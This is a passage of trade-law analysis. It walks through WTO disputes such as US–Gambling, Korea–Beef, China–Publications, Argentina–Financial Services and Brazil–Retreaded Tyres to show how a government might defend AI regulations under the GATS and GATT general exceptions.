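Under Article XIV, a panel first decides whether the measure falls within one of the listed paragraphs and then applies the chapeau. The GATS does not define public morals or public order, so the panel in *US–Gambling* defined both. It took public morals to mean the "standards of right and wrong conduct" that a community or nation upholds, or that others uphold on its behalf, and public order to mean the protection of a society's most basic interests, as expressed in its laws and policies.

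The United States relied on congressional reports and testimony to show that it had adopted the laws because of concerns about money laundering, organized crime, fraud, gambling by minors and pathological gambling. The panel accepted that these concerns fell under public morals, public order or both, without deciding which category applied to each. A legislature that records its reasons for an AI law would therefore give its government's lawyers much of the evidence they need at this stage. The record would not settle the rest of the case, because the necessity test is objective and a panel need not accept a government's own description of its law.

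A footnote limits the public-order exception to cases where there is a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. Antigua argued on appeal that the panel had mentioned this footnote but never decided whether the threats from gambling were serious enough. The Appellate Body disagreed, because the panel had built the footnote into its definition of public order and then applied that definition.

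This made the footnote fairly easy to satisfy, but it left open how serious a threat must be and whether a danger that has not yet caused harm can be "genuine". Both questions could matter for rules on frontier models, since some of the gravest harms they aim to prevent have never happened. A government defending such rules would be wise to plead public morals, or the protection of life and health, as well as public order, because the footnote does not limit those aims.

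### Weighing the measure: the method from Korea–Beef

To decide whether the American laws were necessary, the Appellate Body used a method from an earlier dispute about beef. South Korea had made small shops choose between selling domestic and imported beef. By 1998, about 45,000 shops sold domestic beef and about 5,000 sold imported beef. Korea said the system helped enforce its law against unfair competition, because butchers had been passing off cheaper foreign beef as Korean.

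In *Korea–Beef* (2000), the WTO Appellate Body held that a measure can be "necessary" without being indispensable. It described a range from "indispensable" to merely "making a contribution to" an aim, and placed necessary measures much closer to the indispensable end. A panel decides where a measure falls by weighing the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. The panel also considers whether the government could reasonably have used a less restrictive alternative. It has no formula for combining these factors, but a more important aim and a larger contribution to it can justify a heavier restriction on trade.

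Korea lost on the question of whether alternatives were available. It used ordinary policing, investigations and fines to stop sellers misrepresenting pork, seafood and meat from dairy cattle. It also let restaurants serve both domestic and imported beef, although restaurants sold about 45% of the imported beef. The Appellate Body took this to suggest that ordinary enforcement might work in beef shops too.

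Korea answered that ordinary enforcement could not eliminate fraud, and that it lacked the staff to police thousands of shops around the clock. The Appellate Body accepted that governments may choose their own level of enforcement. However, it doubted that Korea had aimed to eliminate fraud, since that would probably have required a ban on imports. It assumed instead that Korea wanted to reduce fraud considerably, which well-targeted inspections could achieve if Korea spent more on them. It also noted that requiring separate shops shifted the cost of enforcement from the government to imported beef and the shops that sold it.

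An AI regulator could face similar objections. If a government said it would accept no risk of chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, but tolerated the same advice from ordinary websites, a panel might doubt that the government had really chosen such a high level of protection. A shortage of inspectors would also be a weak reason for choosing a more restrictive rule.

### How the gambling laws fared

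The panel in *US–Gambling* described the interests behind the American laws as "vital and important in the highest degree". It found that an outright ban on remote betting must contribute, at least to some extent, to protecting them. According to the WTO report, the Appellate Body saw no error in this and did not ask for figures on how much fraud or underage gambling the laws had prevented. A government defending a less direct rule, such as a duty to publish information, would have more to explain, because it is less obvious that publication prevents harm.

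The laws restricted trade severely, but the panel gave this little weight because of the particular dangers of remote betting. Transactions are fast, international and almost anonymous. New operators can set up easily, and people gamble alone. The United States had cited such features in linking remote betting to money laundering, fraud, compulsive gambling and gambling by minors.

The panel found that the United States had given no concrete evidence that organized crime was especially likely to infiltrate remote betting, and so had not explained why the controls used for in-person gambling would not be enough. This did little harm to the US defence because its other concerns were sufficient. In an AI case, though, a weak link between the technology and the danger could be decisive. A government that regulated AI recruitment tools more strictly than human recruiters would need evidence that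 the tools created different or greater risks, for example by repeating the same error across thousands of applications.

### Who has to prove what

The respondent bears the overall burden of proving that an exception applies, but the Appellate Body split the task of addressing alternative measures between the parties.

The respondent must first make a prima facie case, which means giving the panel enough evidence and argument to weigh the factors and conclude that the rule is necessary. It does not have to list every less restrictive measure and explain why each would fail, a task the Appellate Body considered impracticable and often impossible. If the respondent makes its prima facie case and the complainant names no alternative, the rule passes the necessity test.

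If the complainant names an alternative, the respondent must show why it is not reasonably available. An alternative fails if it is merely theoretical, if the respondent cannot adopt it, or if it would impose an undue burden such as "prohibitive costs or substantial technical difficulties". It also fails if it would not achieve the respondent's chosen level of protection. This last ground is often the most useful to a respondent, because a government that can show its rule prevents more harm than the alternative does not also have to show that the alternative is expensive or difficult.

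Suppose Canada had to defend its source-code deposit for chatbots, the example used earlier. Canada would first explain what its experts look for in the code and how finding it prevents harm. The United States might then propose that developers submit test results, and hand over code only after a serious incident. Canada could reply that some dangers show up in the code before they do in tests. It would need evidence, such as faults its experts had found in products that passed their tests. Without it, Canada would probably lose, since the proposal is plainly workable and intrudes much less on trade secrets.

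A panel may develop its own legal reasoning, but it may not invent a defence or a rebuttal for a party. The United States took a risk by not mentioning Article XIV until its second written submission, in January 2004. The Appellate Body allowed the late defence because Antigua had foreseen it, had a chance to respond and did not object to the timing. If a late defence deprived the complainant of a fair chance to answer, a panel might refuse to consider it.

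### Why the United States did not have to consult Antigua

The panel had originally found that the United States refused Antigua's invitation to negotiate over ways to address the dangers of remote gambling, and that the laws were therefore not necessary. In the panel's view, a government had to explore and exhaust the alternatives that complied with WTO law before it restricted trade, and talks might have produced one. The panel added that the United States had a particular duty to consult because it had promised access to its gambling market.

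The United States accused the panel of creating a "new legal theory" that limited governments' right to regulate. Third World Network, which reported the accusation, defended the panel, arguing that it had found that a requirement arose in this particular case and had not created a general one.

The Appellate Body reversed the panel. It reasoned that consultations are a process with an uncertain result, so a panel cannot compare them with an existing law. A panel can find a law unnecessary only if there is a specific alternative whose effects it can assess. The Appellate Body also found that the promise of market access had no bearing on whether the laws were necessary to protect public morals or order.

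The panel had disregarded alternatives that did not address the special risks of remote gambling, and Antigua had named no others. Antigua objected that the United States had raised its defence so late that Antigua had no proper opportunity to propose more. The Appellate Body held that the panel did not have to consider alternatives that the complainant had failed to identify, and it found all three laws necessary under paragraph (a).

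The United States had also invoked paragraph (c), arguing that the laws helped enforce its federal anti-racketeering statute. The panel had rejected this argument because of the lack of consultations, and the Appellate Body reversed that finding as well. It did not decide whether paragraph (c) applied, since a measure needs to satisfy only one of the listed paragraphs.

The Appellate Body did not hold that controlling online gambling always requires a ban. A better-prepared complainant might have proposed a licensing system with identity checks, spending limits and financial audits, and the United States would have had to explain why that would not protect people as well. A government planning an AI law has a practical reason to consult its trading partners, even though the exception does not require it. They may suggest the alternatives they would later raise before a panel, and the government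 can study them while drafting the law.

### How horse racing defeated the defence

After passing the necessity test, the laws had to satisfy the chapeau, which concerns how a government applies its rule. The United States argued that there was no discrimination, because its laws prohibited remote gambling by Americans and foreigners alike. It did not also argue that any difference in treatment had a good reason, and so was not "arbitrary" or "unjustifiable". Antigua therefore only had to show that a difference existed to defeat the defence.

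The panel helped the United States by comparing remote gambling suppliers only with other remote suppliers. Antigua wanted it to look at the whole gambling industry, including in-person gambling, but the Appellate Body approved the narrower comparison because remote gambling carried distinct risks that might call for distinct rules. The panel also rejected Antigua's claims that several states allowed video lottery terminals and that Nevada let bookmakers take bets over the internet and by telephone.

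On enforcement, Antigua named four American companies, Youbet.com, TVG, Capital OTB and Xpressbet.com, which it said took remote bets without facing prosecution. Yet American prosecutors had won the conviction of an Antiguan operator who had modelled his business on Capital OTB. The United States produced statistics showing that most prosecutions under the three laws concerned gambling entirely within the country, and indicated that a case against Youbet.com was pending. The panel found the evidence inconclusive and counted this against the United States.

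The Appellate Body reversed that finding because five examples were too few to establish discrimination. The panel would have needed to know how many suppliers there were, how the laws were enforced overall and why prosecutors had left some companies alone. Without that evidence, it should have relied on the wording of the laws, which treated everyone the same. This standard makes it difficult to challenge a neutrally worded law with a few examples of uneven enforcement. It might be easier to meet in a dispute about frontier models, because so few companies develop them that five examples could cover much of the industry.

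Antigua's last argument was that the Interstate Horseracing Act, a federal statute on betting across state lines, let American companies take remote bets on horse races while foreign companies remained subject to the criminal laws. The act's definition of a permitted bet includes one placed "via telephone or other electronic media", provided such betting is lawful in both states. The United States replied that the act was a civil statute and could not repeal the criminal laws by implication, and that the ban therefore still covered Americans.

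The panel was not convinced, given the plain wording of the act, and the Appellate Body upheld its finding. The act appeared to allow Americans to take the bets, and the United States, which bore the burden of proof, had not shown otherwise. For this reason alone, it failed to satisfy the chapeau and lost its defence. Neither body found that the act actually allowed the bets.

A respondent therefore has to check all its laws for exemptions, including statutes that seem barely related to the rule in dispute. Suppose a country required a safety assessment before any company offered a frontier model, but its law on public research appeared to exempt models from national laboratories. Even if the assessment was clearly necessary, the defence could fail unless the government showed either that the exemption did not apply or that there was a safety-related reason for it. If the laboratories' models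 never left a secure facility, the government might be able to justify treating them differently.

### A ruling without an effective remedy

USTR's *U.S. Wins Victory on Key Issues in WTO Dispute on Internet Gambling* (2005) said that American restrictions on internet gambling "can stand". This was largely true. The remaining fault concerned horse racing, and the United States could apparently have fixed it by making clear that the ban also applied to American companies taking remote bets on races. It would not have had to open its market to Antigua's online casinos.

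The United States had until 3 April 2006 to comply. In March 2007, a compliance panel found that it had not done so, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*. Antigua then sought permission to retaliate by suspending obligations worth $3.4 billion a year. In an oral statement to the arbitrator, USTR's *United States* (2007), the United States said this was nearly four times Antigua's gross domestic product and put the true loss at no more than $0.5 million a year.

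To settle the amount, the arbitrator had to estimate how much Antigua would have exported if the United States had complied. The decision, the WTO's *United States* (2007), includes a separate opinion on which scenario to use for that estimate. The award was $21 million a year. Antigua could restrict few American services without harming itself, Intellectual Property Watch reported in 2013, so the arbitrator allowed it to suspend protection for American intellectual property instead.

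Antigua moved to use this right in January 2013 but had not done so by June 2014, according to Intellectual Property Watch (2014). Wohl, an analyst at the US International Trade Commission, warned that such a suspension could be difficult and costly. In September 2017, Antigua told the WTO that its losses exceeded $200 million and that the United States had offered less than $2 million (New, 2017, *US Misrepresentations Called Out By Antigua In Online Gambling Case At WTO*). USTR still lists the case as pending.

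The United States also set out to withdraw its commitment on gambling. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) explains that a WTO member can change a services commitment after negotiating with the members affected. After the award, USTR argued that the dispute would become moot once the change was complete. A government that found its AI services covered by an old GATS commitment could try the same route. This would not work for the source-code and data-transfer clauses of the CPTPP and the USMCA. Those clauses are in the treaties themselves, so a government would have to renegotiate them or leave the agreement.

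### A checklist for AI rules

For an AI rule defended under the general exceptions, the method in *US–Gambling* leads to these questions:

1. Which provision of the AI law breaks which commitment? The complainant must prove the breach.
2. Does the rule serve an aim listed in the exception? The respondent must show that it does and, if it relies on public order, that the threat is genuine and sufficiently serious.
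3. Is the rule necessary, given the importance of the aim, the rule's contribution to it and the burden on trade? The respondent must make a prima facie case.
4. Has the complainant named a less restrictive alternative? If so, the respondent must show that it is not reasonably available or would protect less.
5. Does the government treat comparable domestic and foreign suppliers alike, taking account of enforcement and of exemptions in other laws? The respondent must show that it does, or justify the difference, and show that the rule is not a disguised restriction on trade.

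## China–Publications and Argentina–Financial Services: prior review and disclosure rules

AI laws more often require review or disclosure before a company offers a product than impose an outright ban like the one in the American gambling laws. Two later WTO disputes concerned rules of this kind. In *China–Publications*, China let only certain state-owned companies import books and newspapers, because importers had to check the content first. In *Argentina–Financial Services*, Argentina imposed heavier taxes and closer checks on dealings with countries that did not share tax information. Neither panel objected to the government's aim, but both rejected the defence.

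### China's control over importers

When China joined the WTO in 2001, it promised to let all companies in the country import and export goods. The United States complained that China had broken this promise for books, newspapers, electronic publications, films and recordings. Chinese law banned certain content in these products, so someone had to check imports before they reached the public. The importing company did most of this work for reading material, while the government already made the final decision on films, recordings and electronic publications.

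China argued that it had to control who could import to protect public morals. The panel assumed that the banned content could harm public morals in China and accepted that China had chosen a high level of protection, so the main issue was the choice of importers. As ASIL's *Chinese Import Restrictions on Publications and Entertainment Products* observed, governments can expect some deference on how they define public morals, but none on whether a rule is necessary to protect those morals.

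China relied on Article XX(a) of the GATT because the case concerned trade in goods. That article excuses measures "necessary to protect public morals", and Article XIV(a) of the GATS uses the same words and adds public order. The WTO Appellate Body's report on the appeal, *China* (2009), treats the earlier rulings on goods and services as following a single approach to necessity, so its reasoning carries over to AI rules defended under the GATS, the CPTPP or the USMCA. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* (2021), a book chapter on rules for data-driven technology, mistakenly cites the case as a ruling on the GATS exception, but the error makes little difference to the test.

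It was less certain that China could use the GATT exception at all, because the promise it had broken was in its accession agreement, not in the GATT. The panel left this question open, but the Appellate Body held that China could use the exception, because the promise expressly preserved China's right to regulate trade consistently with WTO law and the import restrictions were closely linked to China's regulation of the goods themselves. A government whose treaty lacks such wording may be unable to rely on an exception in another agreement.

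### Which restrictions protected public morals

The panel examined each restriction separately. China had to show that each one helped to protect public morals, and pointing to the value of checking content was not enough.

One rule allowed only wholly state-owned companies to import publications. China argued that checking content was expensive and served only the public, so it could not make private investors pay for it. When the panel asked for an estimate of the cost, China could not give one. The panel was not convinced that the cost was too high for private companies, and saw no sign that state-owned companies would check more carefully. The Appellate Body agreed that China had shown no connection between state ownership and the protection of public morals.

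A related rule excluded companies with foreign investment. China argued that these companies might not understand Chinese values or communicate efficiently with the authorities. The Appellate Body replied that the same qualified people could do the checking regardless of who owned the company.

The panel was more sympathetic to a third rule, which required importers to fit a state plan, reasoning that the authorities could more easily supervise and inspect a small number of importers. The Appellate Body reversed this finding for lack of evidence. China had not submitted the plan, which it said did not exist in writing, and nothing showed that the plan limited the number of importers. China cited a newspaper article that reported 42 approved importers in January 2008, but the article did not mention the plan.

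China also required importers to have a suitable organization and staff with qualifications set by the state. The panel found that this rule did contribute to protecting public morals, and that it would count as necessary if no less restrictive alternative was available. The United States did not appeal this finding.

The Appellate Body also described the evidence a government needs, drawing on an earlier dispute about Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres. A government can use past or present data to show that its rule works. If the benefits have not yet appeared, it can use numerical projections, or reasoning from hypotheses that it has tested and supported with evidence. This helps governments whose AI rules aim to prevent harms that have never occurred. A government that tests models for knowledge of biological weapons need not wait for an attack, but it would need evidence that its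 tests can detect dangerous models. The defence of the state plan failed because a plausible account of how a rule might help is not enough.

China pointed out that imports of newspapers and other publications had grown between 2002 and 2006, but this did not prove its rules harmless, because nobody knew how much companies would have imported without them. The Appellate Body also allowed the panel to consider the burden on companies that wanted to import, since China's commitment concerned who could trade. By the same logic, a panel applying a source-code clause could consider the burden of handing over code even if the developer's sales had not fallen.

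### Why the American alternative succeeded

The United States proposed that the Chinese government carry out all the checks itself before goods cleared customs, and let any company import. The panel found that this would protect public morals at least as well as the rules on staff and the state plan. It would also remove the restrictions on who could import.

China replied that the proposal would require "tremendous restructuring", with trained reviewers in many places and a better electronic system for sending them material. Newspapers in particular would need quick decisions. China also feared losing the second check that customs officers provided.

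These were reasonable concerns, but China offered no figures, and its existing practice weakened its case. The government already made the final decision on films, recordings and electronic publications. It owned all the companies that paid to check reading material, so moving the work into government offices would not necessarily cost it more. Chinese law also allowed the government to charge fees for the service. One state-owned importer already used internet technology to check content more efficiently, and China did not explain why the government could not do the same. The American proposal also did not require a single central office, so the government could still have placed reviewers at customs posts.

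The Appellate Body held that every alternative involves some change, and that a government claiming that an alternative is an undue burden must prove it with evidence. It upheld the finding that China's restrictions were not necessary. It added that China could comply in a way other than the one the United States proposed. Qin, a law professor at Wayne State University, wrote that compliance would require China to restructure its censorship regime, which it was apparently not prepared to do.

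The ruling leaves governments free to review products before release, since the alternative proposed by the United States kept the review and changed only who carried it out. The risk for an AI regulator comes from the conditions it attaches to the review. Suppose Canada required a laboratory to approve each powerful model before release, and accepted only Canadian-owned laboratories. If this broke a trade commitment, Canada could probably justify requiring qualified staff and secure premises. To justify the ownership condition, it would need evidence that foreign-owned laboratories tested models less well or were more likely to leak the models' secrets. The complainant could propose that Canada accept any qualified laboratory or have the government do the testing.

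Canada might answer that its government had too few experts to test every model. That could be a stronger argument than China's, because few people can evaluate the most capable models. Canada would still have to show how many experts it had, how long each test took and what hiring more would cost. The argument would be hard to sustain if a government agency already tested similar models. If Canada's own agency did all the testing from the start, the complainant could not propose government review as an alternative and would have to suggest something lighter, such as tests by the developer.

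### Argentina's list of cooperative countries

Argentina wanted to stop its taxpayers from hiding money abroad. By one estimate, they held $210 billion offshore in 2015 and had declared only $30 billion of it (Delimatsis and Hoekman 2018, *National Tax Regulation, Voluntary International Standards, and the GATS*). A 2013 decree classed a country as "cooperative" if it exchanged tax information with Argentina under an agreement, or had started negotiating such an agreement. Argentina applied stricter rules to dealings with all other countries.

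For example, when an Argentine borrower paid interest to a foreign lender, Argentina taxed the lender's presumed profit at 35%. It presumed that profit made up 43% of the payment if the lender was in a cooperative country, and 100% if it was not. The tax therefore came to 15.05% of the interest in the first case and 35% in the second.

Panama, which was then on the non-cooperative list, challenged eight such rules. It relied mainly on the most-favoured-nation duty in Article II of the GATS, which requires a government to treat services and suppliers from one WTO member no less favourably than "like" ones from any other country. The panel found all eight rules broke this duty. Argentina defended six of them under Article XIV(c), which covers measures necessary to enforce other laws. The table shows four of the six.

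| Stricter rule for non-cooperative countries | Law that Argentina said the rule helped to enforce |
|---|---|
| Higher tax on interest paid to lenders there | Gains Tax Law, on who must pay tax and on which income |
| Money arriving from there counts as unexplained income unless the taxpayer proves its origin | Gains Tax Law, the same provisions |
| Companies from there may have to submit more documents to register a branch in Buenos Aires | Company law, on the registration of foreign companies |
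| Investors there need central bank approval to buy foreign currency and take their money home | Law against Money Laundering, on reporting suspicious operations |

Several of these rules in effect required the disclosure of information. AI regulators may require similar disclosures from developers to enforce laws on discrimination, fraud or safety.

### The three-part test of Article XIV(c)

Before it considers necessity, a panel applies a test that the WTO Appellate Body's *Argentina* (2016) sets out in detail. The respondent must:

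1. identify the domestic law that its measure helps to enforce;
2. show that this law is itself consistent with WTO law (under another trade agreement, with that agreement);
3. show that the measure is designed to secure compliance with the law.

For the first part, the respondent should name specific obligations. Panama argued that the panel had looked only at the general objectives of Argentina's tax laws. The Appellate Body rejected this argument because the panel had also examined two articles of the Gains Tax Law, which specify whom Argentina taxes and on what income. A government that demanded records about an AI recruitment tool should likewise cite the article that forbids employers to reject applicants because of their sex, since a general commitment to fairness would be much weaker support. The respondent may name several laws, but one is enough if the measure is designed to enforce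 it and is necessary for that purpose.

The second part is easier to meet than it sounds, because a panel presumes that a law is consistent until someone proves otherwise. Some of Argentina's disputed rules were in the same statutes as the obligations they enforced. The panel held that one inconsistent provision does not make the rest of a statute inconsistent. The Appellate Body warned that it sometimes could, but Panama had not appealed this point. A single AI act can therefore contain both a safety duty and a power to demand information to enforce that duty, provided the duty itself is consistent.

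A measure fails the third part if it is incapable of securing compliance with the obligation, but it does not have to guarantee compliance. Panama argued that Argentina's tax rules went too far because they also affected honest transactions. The panel answered that if the authorities could identify fraudulent transactions in advance, they would not need the rules. The Appellate Body agreed that nobody can know which transactions are honest without examining them.

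This reasoning would help a regulator that demanded information from every maker of recruitment software even though only some products were biased. The complainant could still propose a narrower rule, such as checking a sample of products, and the regulator would have to explain why that rule would protect applicants less.

A respondent must also defend the part of its measure that caused the breach. If an AI law broke the USMCA by requiring developers to hand over source code, the government could not justify that requirement by showing that the law's separate duty to report accidents had saved lives.

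### Why the rules were necessary but the list was arbitrary

The panel accepted that all six rules were necessary. It considered protecting the tax system vitally important, and found that the rules discouraged evasion and gave officials information they would otherwise lack. The rules also worked better together, because a taxpayer blocked by one rule could otherwise try another route. None of them banned trade, and Panama had not named a specific alternative that would work as well.

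Argentina lost on the chapeau because of how it had treated Panama. In January 2014, after Panama had brought the case, Argentina moved Panama to the cooperative list, although the two countries had no agreement to exchange tax information and were not negotiating one. Delimatsis and Hoekman note that Panama told the panel it had not asked for negotiations. Argentina said it was reviewing Panama's status, but Panama was still on the cooperative list when the panel finished its report. The Qatari newspaper The Peninsula reported that Panama also objected to Argentina listing Cyprus, Gibraltar and Hong Kong as non-cooperative even though they had begun negotiations.

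Argentina was therefore not following its own criteria. It could hardly justify treating other countries more strictly for withholding tax information when it had exempted Panama, which also withheld it. The WTO panel concluded that Argentina had applied the six rules in a way that amounted to arbitrary and unjustifiable discrimination. Argentina had defended the other two rules as prudent financial regulation, but that defence failed because of the same listing practice.

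The blog post *WTO Panel Report on Argentine “Sanctions” Against Panama Tax Haven* (2015) pointed out that this victory was odd, because Panama won on the ground that Argentina had treated it too well compared with others. The post also concluded that any WTO member can complain about unequal treatment between countries, even if it benefits from that treatment.

### What the appeal changed

Both governments appealed, and the Appellate Body reversed the finding that Argentina had broken the most-favoured-nation duty. It held that the panel had wrongly analysed whether services from the two groups of countries were "like", which depends on whether they compete with each other. Without that finding there was no breach, so the Appellate Body did not recommend that Argentina change its rules. According to Third World Network, it took "no view" on whether the services were alike. *How to Disappear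 a Panel Report* (Tucker, 2016) argued that the reversal effectively nullified the whole report.

The reasoning on Article XIV is still useful. Panama appealed the panel's finding that the rules were necessary, but failed to show an error. The Appellate Body cautioned, however, that a panel should assess how much a measure contributes to its objective and how much it restricts trade, not just note that it does both. Neither government appealed the finding that Argentina had applied its rules arbitrarily. A later panel could follow that finding, although there is no longer a breach for the exception to excuse.

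The appeal also made exceptions more important. The panel had held that it should consider Argentina's lack of tax information when deciding whether the treatment was less favourable. The Appellate Body disagreed. If services are alike, a rule that puts some of them at a competitive disadvantage is less favourable treatment, even if the government had a good reason for it. The government must justify the rule under an exception, where it bears the burden of proof.

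Delimatsis and Hoekman thought that the Appellate Body reached the right result for the wrong reasons. They wanted it to say more about Article XIV, because Argentina's rules were aimed at its own taxpayers rather than at foreign banks. They also warned that the ruling could make likeness depend on how each country regulates its companies. An AI regulator could use that idea to argue that a model from a country with no safety oversight is not like a model from a country with strict oversight. If a panel agreed, stricter treatment of the first model would not be a breach, but the Appellate Body did not settle the point.

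### Country lists and demands for information in AI law

AI laws could easily include country lists like Argentina's. A government might ask for less paperwork from developers in countries whose regulators share test results or accident reports with it. *Argentina–Financial Services* suggests that a panel could accept this arrangement as necessary to enforce a safety law. To satisfy the chapeau, the government would have to apply its published criteria to every country, including allies and countries it was in a trade dispute with. It should record its reasons for each decision and remove countries from the list if they stop sharing information.

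Similar lists already exist for personal data. The EU lets companies send such data more freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate, and *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* notes that restricting transfers to other countries could conflict with the most-favoured-nation duty. If the EU had to defend the restrictions under Article XIV(c), the consistency of its decisions about individual countries would matter as much as the quality of its privacy law.

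A regulator also has to be careful with the information it collects. The chapter gives the example of officials who illegally pass a foreign company's technical secrets to domestic competitors, which could violate the chapeau even if the demand for the information was necessary.

The chapter predicts that, for now, panels are likely to accept demands for source code and algorithms. It suggests that self-regulation by companies may sometimes work better than detailed laws, but that governments may doubt standards that industry develops without enough official oversight. Panels would therefore probably treat self-regulation as an addition to such laws rather than as an alternative. *China–Publications* gives some reason to doubt that panels will accept demands for code. A complainant does not have to propose self-regulation, and could suggest that the regulator test the product itself without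 seeing the code. The chapter also acknowledges that experts disagree about how much code reveals about why an algorithm discriminates. A government that demands code would therefore need evidence that inspecting it can reveal problems that testing the product would miss.

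## How often the defence has worked: tobacco packaging, GM corn and sandeel fishing

The United States, China and Argentina all failed to justify their rules, as have most governments that relied on a general exception at the WTO. Public Citizen, an American consumer group and a critic of many trade agreements, has tracked the results since 2005. The fourth edition of its count, *WTO General Exceptions* (Rangel, 2022), found that only two of 48 attempts had succeeded. A government drafting an AI law needs to know how much of this record is due to the legal tests and how much to the kinds of rule that end up in disputes.

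### Where the defences failed

Rangel included a defence only if the final adjudicator found that the measure broke a WTO rule. He treated complaints by several governments about one measure as a single case, but counted each exception separately if the adjudicators examined it separately. Brazil's defence of its industrial tax programmes and Indonesia's defence of its import licensing rules therefore count three times each. Nearly all the defences concerned goods.

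| Stage | Defences that reached it | Defences that failed there |
|---|---|---|
| Will the adjudicators consider the exception at all? | 48 | 8 |
| Does the measure serve an aim in the exception? | 40 | 9 |
| Is the measure necessary for that aim, or related to it? | 31 | 17 |
| Does it satisfy the chapeau? | 14 | 12 |

Most of the eight defences that failed at the outset involved food safety or technical requirements, which have their own WTO agreements. When Indonesia challenged a US ban on flavoured cigarettes, for example, the panel found a breach of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade and did not consider the argument that the ban protected young people's health. Such losses are weak evidence of how strict the exceptions are.

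Six of the nine defences that failed over the aim relied on the exception for enforcing other laws, the goods counterpart of Article XIV(c) of the GATS. India, for instance, had required some solar power developers to use Indian-made cells, and argued that this helped it comply with international climate agreements. The Appellate Body held that "laws or regulations" in the exception meant rules within India's domestic legal system. On that reasoning, a government could not defend an AI rule as a way of enforcing an international declaration on AI unless the declaration had become part of its own law. No government that invoked the GATT's public morals exception failed over the aim.

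Of the 23 defences that had to meet the necessity test, 14 (61%) failed it. Eight others had only to show that the measure was "relating to" its aim, and three (37.5%) failed to do so. The GATT uses this looser wording for the conservation of natural resources, but the GATS paragraphs that the CPTPP and the USMCA borrow for digital trade all use "necessary". Both successful defences came under the looser wording, so on Rangel's count no measure has passed both the necessity test and the chapeau.

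The true failure rate for necessity may be higher than 61%. In the Indonesian dispute, the panel skipped to the chapeau, and Rangel assumed for simplicity that all three defences had passed the earlier stages. Excluding those three, 14 of 20 (70%) failed. He also found that in every failure after 2007, the adjudicators had questioned how much the measure contributed to its aim. That is slightly too broad for *China–Publications*, where the rule on importers' staff did contribute to its aim but failed because of the alternative the United States proposed. Still, weak evidence of contribution is clearly a common reason for losing.

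### What the failure rate leaves out

The total depends partly on what counts as a success. France banned asbestos in 1997, Canada complained, and a WTO panel found the ban justified under the exception for life and health. The Appellate Body agreed, but it also found that the ban had broken no rule, so Rangel left the case out. An earlier count by Public Citizen treated it as the only success in 44 attempts. *The first twenty cases under GATT article XX* (Moran, 2017) found two successes among the first twenty appeals. One of Rangel's two successes dates from 2018, so Moran's two presumably include the asbestos case. Including it would barely change the overall success rate, but it would be the only complete success under the necessity test, and it concerned health.

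A more serious objection is that disputes are not a random sample of government rules. Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa cautioned in *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases* (1993) that very little of the government behaviour covered by GATT law reached a legal proceeding. Governments choose which cases to bring, and they have little reason to spend years challenging a rule that has a strong defence. Complainants therefore win most WTO disputes of every kind. According to Public Citizen's *With Major Reforms Needed to WTO Rules and Procedures*, the challenged policy survived in 22 of 242 completed cases, or 9%.

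Rangel argues that the even lower success rate of the exceptions shows an imbalance in the system, but the two rates are not comparable. His 48 defences include only measures already found to breach a rule, while the respondents in the 242 cases could also win by showing that they had broken no rule.

The count also misses losses, because it excludes rules that governments dropped after a threat of litigation. At the launch of Rangel's report, recorded in Public Citizen's *WTO vs. Policy Space*, the law professor Jane Kelsey called this danger "regulatory chill". She accused governments of presenting the exceptions as full protection when they were largely ineffective. Nobody knows how many rules governments have abandoned under threat, or how many sound rules went unchallenged.

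Some of the losses could also be fixed. METI, Japan's trade ministry, points out that a government may not need to rewrite a measure that fails only the chapeau, because it can apply the measure differently. The United States did something like this after losing a case over its ban on shrimp caught without devices that let sea turtles escape from nets. The Appellate Body had objected that the United States negotiated seriously with only some of the affected countries and insisted that others adopt essentially its own programme. The United States opened talks with the rest, made its requirements more flexible, and won in 2001.

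The United States took longer to fix its labelling rules for dolphin-safe tuna. Mexico complained in 2009 that the rules were strict about the fishing method its fleet used and lax about methods that harmed dolphins elsewhere. The United States tightened the rules for other fisheries in 2013, lost again, revised them further and won in 2018. The count therefore includes both American policies under failures and again under successes. The EU lost a case over its ban on seal products because of an exemption for Indigenous hunters, then rewrote the exemption and kept the ban. But in three of the twelve chapeau losses, all Indonesian, the panel never decided whether the measures were necessary, so applying them better might not have saved them.

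The sample is small, as Rangel acknowledged at the launch. He found that the success rate on necessity fell after 2007 from 40% (two passes in five attempts) to 35% (six in seventeen). An undated Public Citizen page is not a usable update because it gives inconsistent counts, two successes in 48 attempts and 48 rejections in 50. At least one later defence has failed. In 2024, a WTO panel rejected the EU's defence of its limits on palm-oil biofuels, again because of the chapeau.

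### Brazil–Retreaded Tyres: benefits that appear later

Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres, which are worn tyres with a new tread. They wear out sooner than new ones, and car tyres can usually be retreaded only once, so the imports soon became waste. Mosquitoes that carry dengue breed in water that collects in discarded tyres, and burning tyres give off toxic smoke. The EU complained about the ban, and Brazil relied on the exception for life and health.

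Brazil could not show how many people the ban had kept from falling ill. In its 2007 ruling, the Appellate Body held that the ban's contribution had to be "material, not merely marginal or insignificant", especially because an import ban restricts trade so heavily. But it accepted that some measures, such as those against climate change or slow-developing diseases, take time to show results. It also recognized that a complex problem may need several measures, whose individual effects may be hard to isolate in the short term. Brazil therefore had to show only that the ban was likely to make a material contribution. The Appellate Body later applied the same standard to China's import rules.

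The panel had followed the argument step by step. Without the imports, Brazilian drivers would buy new tyres or tyres retreaded in Brazil. Workshops could later retread many of the new ones, so each tyre would last longer. Fewer waste tyres would mean fewer places for mosquitoes to breed and less fuel for fires. The panel checked the weaker steps, including whether Brazilian workshops did retread used domestic tyres. It did not quantify the reduction in waste or disease, and the Appellate Body did not require it to.

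The EU proposed that Brazil improve how it collected and disposed of old tyres. The Appellate Body rejected this as an alternative to Brazil's ban because landfills, stockpiles and incinerators carried their own risks, and cleaner recycling methods were expensive or could handle only a small number of tyres. Brazil also already had a collection scheme, and a measure used alongside a ban cannot easily replace the ban, since dropping either would weaken the policy.

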